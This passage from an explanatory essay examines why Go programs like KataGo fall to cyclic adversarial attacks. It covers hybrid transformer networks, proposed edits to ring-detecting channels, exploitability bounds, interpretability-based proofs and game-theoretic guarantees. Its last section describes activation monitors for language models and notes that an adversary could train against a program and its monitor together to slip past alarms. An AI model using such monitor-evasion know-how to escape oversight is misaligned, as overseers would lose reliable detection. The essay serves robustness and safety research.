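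The networks' forecasts of who would own the stones at the end of the game help explain the difference. The forecast for a point runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a fully confident forecast for the wrong player has a squared error of 4. A network that always answered 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. ResTNet's was 1.07, much better but still slightly worse than always answering 0. ResTNet's error varied widely between games, from below 0.1 in some to above 1 in 11 of the 24.

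ResTNet also did better on ladders. Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each, much like a probe, to predict whether a ladder would succeed. On new positions, the convolutional network's predictions were 59% accurate and ResTNet's were 80% accurate. The improvement therefore seems to extend to other long patterns, as expected if the transformer blocks help the network connect distant parts of the board.

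### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different things.

| | Tseng and colleagues' transformer | ResTNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 16 transformer layers | 7 convolutional and 3 transformer blocks |
| Training | Self-play | Human games |
| Start of the test games | Empty board | Ring already on the board |
| Success of the original adversary | 2.5% at 512 visits | 23.91% |
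| Success of an adversary trained against it | 78% at 65,536 visits | Not tested |

Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet against an attack developed against KataGo, and it might do much worse against an adversary trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer won 97.5% of its games against the original adversary, and would have seemed almost immune if they had stopped there. They then trained an adversary against the transformer, which showed that it was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues also mention another team's hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

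Some of ResTNet's advantage may be unrelated to rings. It is a stronger player overall, winning 60.9% of its games against small KataGo networks on the full board, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. The adversary also normally predicts its opponent's moves using KataGo's network, which may predict another convolutional network better than a hybrid like ResTNet. But the adversary's predictions can't explain ResTNet's lower error in forecasting ownership, which suggests that it evaluates many rings more accurately.

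The convolutional network in this study also provides some evidence that self-play alone is not to blame. It learned entirely from human games, yet in 11 of the 24 games its error was above 3.6, close to the worst possible score. A network can evidently learn to misjudge rings without playing itself. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play.

Researchers could test whether the hybrid design is more robust by training a new adversary against each of the two ten-block networks with the same budget. If the hybrid's adversary needed much more computing power to reach the same win rate, the design would have helped. Ju and colleagues did not run this test. They also report no search budget for the games they did play, which makes their figures hard to compare with those for superhuman programs.

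### KataGo's own transformers

In mid-2026, the strongest network with a reliable rating in KataGo's public training run was still convolutional, but by early August KataGo's developers had released a design based on transformers too. AI Sensei, a company that provides online Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network is significantly stronger with the same amount of search and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Transformers are therefore no longer the weaker choice for Go that they were in Tseng and colleagues' experiment.

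The notice doesn't mention rings, and there seems to be no published test of these networks on cyclic positions. A low error rate on known rings would be hard to interpret anyway, because KataGo's training now includes many of them. A better test would compare a transformer with a convolutional network trained on the same games, and then train a new adversary against each. KataGo's public run already trains networks of several designs on shared data, so the comparison may not require much new training of the networks themselves, but training the adversaries would still take a lot of compute. Given what happened to the earlier transformer, an adaptive attack would probably succeed, so the amount of compute it needed would be more informative than whether it succeeded.

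### Editing the channels that respond to rings

The most direct repair would change the faulty calculation inside KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues found that channels M4 and K15 at layer 26 respond to closing a ring. They suggested the layer as a possible place for "targeted interventions" to make KataGo more robust, but nobody seems to have reported trying one.

The experiment could begin with activation patching on about a thousand minimal pairs that vary the size of the ring and the groups inside it. For each pair, a researcher would run KataGo on the closed ring, overwrite the two channels (722 of the layer's 92,416 activations) with their values from the open ring, and measure how much of the error in the win estimate disappears. Patching in the other direction should make KataGo misjudge the open ring. Each pair takes four runs of the network, two normal and two patched, so the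 whole test needs about as many runs as KataGo uses for one move at 4,096 visits.

For comparison, the researcher would patch other channels chosen at random, and also patch M4 and K15 in pairs of positions that have no rings and differ only in whether an ordinary group lives or dies.

Patching alone wouldn't give KataGo a defence it could use in a game, because there would be no open version of the ring to copy activations from. The researcher could instead hold the two channels at their average values from ordinary positions. Black's and White's turns would need separate averages, since the sign of the activations depends on who is to move. Another option is to retrain only the weights that feed the two channels, using positions with rings.

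If the patching hardly changes the win estimate, the channels only reflect an error that happens elsewhere, and editing them won't help. This is possible because each block of KataGo's network adds its output to a running total that later blocks use, so the error could reach the value head without passing through these channels.

Patching could also correct the estimate for rings but change it just as much in the pairs without rings. That would mean the channels carry general information about who is winning, and editing them would damage KataGo's judgement of ordinary positions.

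If the effect were specific to rings, the next step would be to play games with the edited network. The network should still beat ordinary opponents as often as before, and it should recognise rings that live. An edit that made KataGo treat every ring as doomed would stop the cyclic adversary, but KataGo would also give up safe two-headed dragons. The edit might also work only for rings like those used to design it. It would then have the same limitation as retraining on examples, and a new adversary would probably find a ring that it doesn't cover.

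The strongest evidence for interpretability would be an edit that is designed on small rings, also corrects large ones, and makes KataGo harder to attack than a copy retrained on the same small rings. Similar repairs have had some success in other networks. Adding a vector to Leela Chess Zero's activations recovered most of the solutions it had found and then dropped, and strengthening weights in the Sokoban network let it solve larger mazes. But neither network then faced an opponent trained to get around the change.

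## From understanding to a guarantee

Unlike the attacks on repaired programs, a guarantee would have to cover every possible opponent, including those that nobody has trained.

### What a guarantee has to bound

The adversaries' win rates gave lower bounds on KataGo's exploitability, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. The full definition of exploitability compares an agent with perfect play. With a win again scored as 1 and a loss as −1, let v* be the score that perfect play secures with a given colour, and v(π, b) the score of agent π with that colour against its best possible opponent b. Then

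exploitability = ½ [(v*_Black − v_Black(π, b)) + (v*_White − v_White(π, b))]

A perfect player has an exploitability of 0. Under perfect play, one colour's score is the negative of the other's, so the two v* terms cancel. Exploitability is then just the best opponent's average score, so calculating a bound doesn't require knowing the result of perfect play.

If a program always plays the same move in the same position and there are no draws, its exploitability can only be 0 or 1, because one winning line beats it every time. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line is therefore as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs.

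To find an upper bound, a computer would generally have to search the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, and Go has about 10^170.

Test games can't substitute for a guarantee. KataGo's May 2023 network lost none of its 400 games at 1,600 visits against the original cyclic adversary. If its true loss rate is p, the chance of losing none is (1 − p)^400, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0075. So with 95% confidence, the loss rate is below about 0.75%, but only against that adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network, even though KataGo was searching more deeply. More wins against the original adversary would have lowered the 0.75% bound without making the further-trained adversary any less likely to win.

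### Turning an explanation into a proof

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is over a finite set of inputs is to run it on all of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small networks to find shorter proofs.

Researchers trained 151 transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

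The researchers first worked out how the networks do this. Attention goes mostly to the larger numbers, and the network copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share of attention by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 12, 7, 3, then 12 gets roughly 92% of the attention and 10 gets most of the rest, so the network answers 12.

A proof then consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument has to hold for every network of this design, whether or not the explanation fits it. If the explanation is wrong, the number will be low, but the network's true accuracy will still be at least that high.

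One shortcut relies on attention being a weighted average, so the combined influence of several smaller numbers can't be worse than that of the most misleading one among them. For the input 5, 20, 40, 30, the program can check simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last number and contain at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 40, 30 and 20, 20, 40, 30. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The program therefore only has to check triples of numbers instead of all sets of four.

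Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Attention to a number depends on that number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the input, so the program can treat the two separately and work with pairs.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
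| Pairs, with a cruder way of adding up bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. For example, one pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a simplified version with only that pattern is nearly exact. But the attention weights are a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

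### A proof that exposed a gap in the explanation

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a task that earlier researchers believed they had explained. (This is Wilson Wu, not KataGo's David Wu.) They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to take two rearrangements of five objects and name the rearrangement that results from combining them. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

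According to their explanation, the network's units form circuits with a useful symmetry. The score that such a circuit gives to a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. If the circuit is right for one input, it is therefore right for all 14,400. The proof uses this in four steps:

1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
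2. It calculates how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the right answer leads by 4 points and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and proved nothing for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks deviated from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the units that the symmetry requires. For the 55 networks without such deviations, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%.

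An older explanation of the same task yielded a guarantee of 0% for every network. Yet when Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier team's interventions on a network that the older explanation could not fit, the results still supported that explanation. Wu and colleagues add that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because researchers may have turned a good explanation into a clumsy proof.

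### Larger networks and narrower guarantees

In both studies, researchers had to devise a proof for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes a model's activations in several layers using one shared list of features. The proof follows the description's error from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ Kₗ × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

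Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input. For a language model with 33 million weights, the method gives meaningful bounds within some individual layers, but its bounds for the whole model are too loose to guarantee anything.

Other researchers have proved that an explanation stays accurate near particular inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched image-recognition networks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce the whole network's output. They proved that their circuits match the network on every image within a set distance of the chosen images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching after a tiny change to the image. But this kind of proof does not show that the network is right, because a matching circuit also reproduces the network's mistakes.

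In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simpler networks that researchers often use as stand-ins for a language model when interpreting it. They calculated how far a stand-in can depart from GPT-2, an early language model, when someone replaces words with synonyms. The gap was larger in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with the proof in mind cut the certified gap by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since replacing a single word changed its prediction in 21% of cases.

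Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because their tools can't yet handle a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms near particular inputs, and it reports that exact verification methods scale poorly to attention layers. That is a problem for Go too, now that KataGo has transformer networks.

### The distance to a Go program

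| | Largest of four numbers | Combining rearrangements | KataGo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | One attention layer | One hidden layer | 40 blocks in the network first attacked |
| Possible inputs | 16.8 million | 14,400 | About 10^170 decision points |
| Right answer | Trivial to compute | Trivial to compute | Unknown in most positions |
| Search | None | None | Often thousands of visits a move |
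| Guarantee | Average accuracy | Average accuracy | Needed against every opponent |

The type of guarantee matters as much as the difference in size. An adversary chooses which positions arise, so a high average accuracy offers little protection if the errors are concentrated in rare positions such as large rings. A proved accuracy of 100% would be enough because it covers every input, and Wu and colleagues achieved this for at least one of their networks. Researchers could also restrict the average to positions with rings, but they would have to know about rings beforehand.

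Unlike Go, the small tasks also allow researchers to run every possible case and compare the result with their proofs. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could still do this.

### From complete understanding to safe play

The argument that enough understanding would make a Go program safe needs four premises:

1. Researchers can explain what the network computes in every relevant position.
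2. They can prove that whatever the explanation leaves out is too small to change the network's judgement.
3. They can define a blunder in a way that a computer can check.
4. A proof about the network also covers the moves that the program chooses after searching.

If all four hold and the check finds no blunders, no opponent can win by provoking a blunder. Even a perfect explanation of the 2022 KataGo network would only prove that it loses its ring-shaped groups of stones, so developers would have to repair the program before it could pass the check.

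Researchers are far from a complete explanation of any strong Go network. In Leela Zero, the inputs they traced to the main channel for ladders reproduce only about two fifths of its effect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but that this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

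Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled for ordinary, mostly fixable reasons. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, complete explanations may be much closer than they seem, but understanding most neurons is still not enough for a proof, because KataGo's misjudgement of rings could depend on the neurons that remain unexplained.

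Proofs have a great advantage over probes and test positions. The program works from the weights, so it covers rare positions without needing examples. In principle, it could fail on large rings and so reveal the blind spot to someone who had never thought of rings. This would work only if the proof succeeded almost everywhere else, because a bound that is useless for every position doesn't single out rings.

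**Unexplained error.** Under worst-case assumptions, small errors can grow enormously in a deep network. If each of 40 blocks can magnify an error by a factor of at most 1.5, an error of 0.001 at the start could reach about 11,000 by the end, even if no block adds error of its own. The real error may stay tiny, but a proof has to allow for the larger figure unless someone can show why the errors don't build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

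They suggest settling for estimates of the typical error instead. This could work well for ordinary inputs, but an adversary is trained to look for unusual ones. Developers might do better to train networks that are easier to verify, as Ladner and Althoff did with their stand-ins, though a Go network trained this way might play worse.

**Defining a blunder.** In theory, a blunder is a move that turns a winning position into a losing one under perfect play. A program that never made one from a winning start would have an exploitability of 0. But nobody can check this on a full-sized board without solving Go. Tseng and colleagues' standard is a mistake that an ordinary player would avoid. This captures what people care about, but a computer can't check it either.

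Researchers could pick a narrower statement that follows directly from the rules. For example, the network should never rate a ring as safe when the opponent is about to capture it and the owner could not win the stones back. But KataGo's last chance to save the ring tends to come several moves before the capture. A useful statement would have to cover that earlier position, and deciding whether the ring is already doomed there means working through the fight move by move.

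Even a narrow statement covers a vast number of boards. If 100 points outside the fight can each be black, white or empty, there are about 5 × 10^47 combinations, though not all of them are legal. Proofs about small changes to an input don't help much either. Changing any two points of a Go board gives only about 260,000 variants, so a computer can test them all. Changing ten points gives about 10^22, too many to test, and even a single stone can reverse the result of a fight.

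KataGo's search averages the network's evaluations over the continuations it has examined. Suppose it has examined ten continuations after a move, and the opponent overlooks a winning capture in nine of them and finds it in the tenth. Even if the network evaluates all ten correctly, the average gives a losing move a 90% chance of winning. More visits will shift the average towards the value of the opponent's best reply, but how soon depends on the policy head. A proof would therefore have to cover the value head, the policy head and every search tree that the two could produce together.

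Search could make the proof easier, because the network would only have to recognise the danger once it came within reach of the search. But someone would then have to prove that the search always examines the right line in time. KataGo still chose a losing move in five positions after a billion visits, so that is not a safe assumption.

### Guarantees from the training method

Game theorists have a different route to a guarantee, which requires no explanation of the finished program. They design training methods that provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. One family of methods minimises regret, which is how much better a player would have done over T rounds by using the best single strategy throughout:

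R = maxₐ Σₜ [vₜ(a) − vₜ(πₜ)]

Here vₜ(a) is what strategy a would have scored in round t, and vₜ(πₜ) is the average score of the strategy that the player used. Some learning rules guarantee that R is at most k√T for some constant k, whatever the opponent does. If two such learners play each other in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most

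k / √T

With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound falls to a tenth of its value. It is an upper bound over all opponents, which the attacks on KataGo could not provide. The method also doesn't require a definition of a blunder, because it works from the results of the games.

The size of the game limits the standard method, counterfactual regret minimisation. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the method stores a table with an entry for every situation a player can face. With compression, researchers have applied it to games with up to 10^14 such situations. Go has more than 10^150 times as many.

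Larger games require a neural network in place of the table, which weakens the guarantee. Updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but a network uses the same weights for every position, so what it learns from common positions also changes its evaluation of rare ones. David Wu's remarks about false eyes and rings suggest that KataGo's blind spot arose this way.

Population methods, which keep adding new strategies trained to beat the existing ones, run into a similar problem. Their theory assumes each new strategy is a true best response, but in Go, researchers can only train approximate ones, and several of the adversaries trained against KataGo got stuck on inferior attacks. Perolat and colleagues add that such methods may need an exponentially large number of strategies to represent optimal play.

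Their own program, DeepNash, learned Stratego, a board game in which the players hide the identity of their pieces. Its game tree is far larger than that of Go. Ordinary self-play can go round in circles, with each new strategy beating the last. To prevent this, DeepNash's training method gives each player a reference strategy and changes the reward for a move a to

reward − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′) / π′_ref(a′))

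The second term discourages a player from moving away from its reference strategy π_ref. The third is the same adjustment for the opponent's move a′, with the opposite sign, so the game stays zero-sum. The constant η sets the strength of both. With these rewards, the players' strategies provably settle at a fixed point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In matching pennies, where each player secretly chooses heads or tails, the researchers started from a reference strategy of 99.9% heads. The first round ended with one player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Further rounds brought the players closer to equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy.

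The process provably converges for small games like this one. For Stratego, Perolat and colleagues report only that it appears to converge in practice. They could not measure DeepNash's exploitability during training, because computing a best response in Stratego is intractable. They also adjusted the trained strategy to remove very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes, and the convergence proof doesn't cover these adjustments.

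The evidence for DeepNash's strength therefore comes from matches. It won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs and 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players. Like the 400 clean games of the May 2023 KataGo network, these results apply only to the opponents it faced. A former world champion on the team had also found weaknesses in successive versions, and the researchers used these findings to improve the program.

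### Partial explanations as monitors

Even an incomplete explanation of a network can help people detect unwanted behaviour. Lindsey describes monitors that inspect a language model's activations for signs of such behaviour that don't appear in its written reasoning. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier than explaining a network completely, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

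A similar monitor for KataGo might watch channels M4 and K15 at layer 26, which respond when a ring closes, and raise an alarm during the game. It could be useful even if we didn't fully understand how the network evaluates rings, as long as it caught most dangerous positions and gave few false alarms. But an adversary could train against the program and its monitor together until it found a ring that set off no alarm. KataGo would also need a good response to a warning, because searching longer would not always save the ring.
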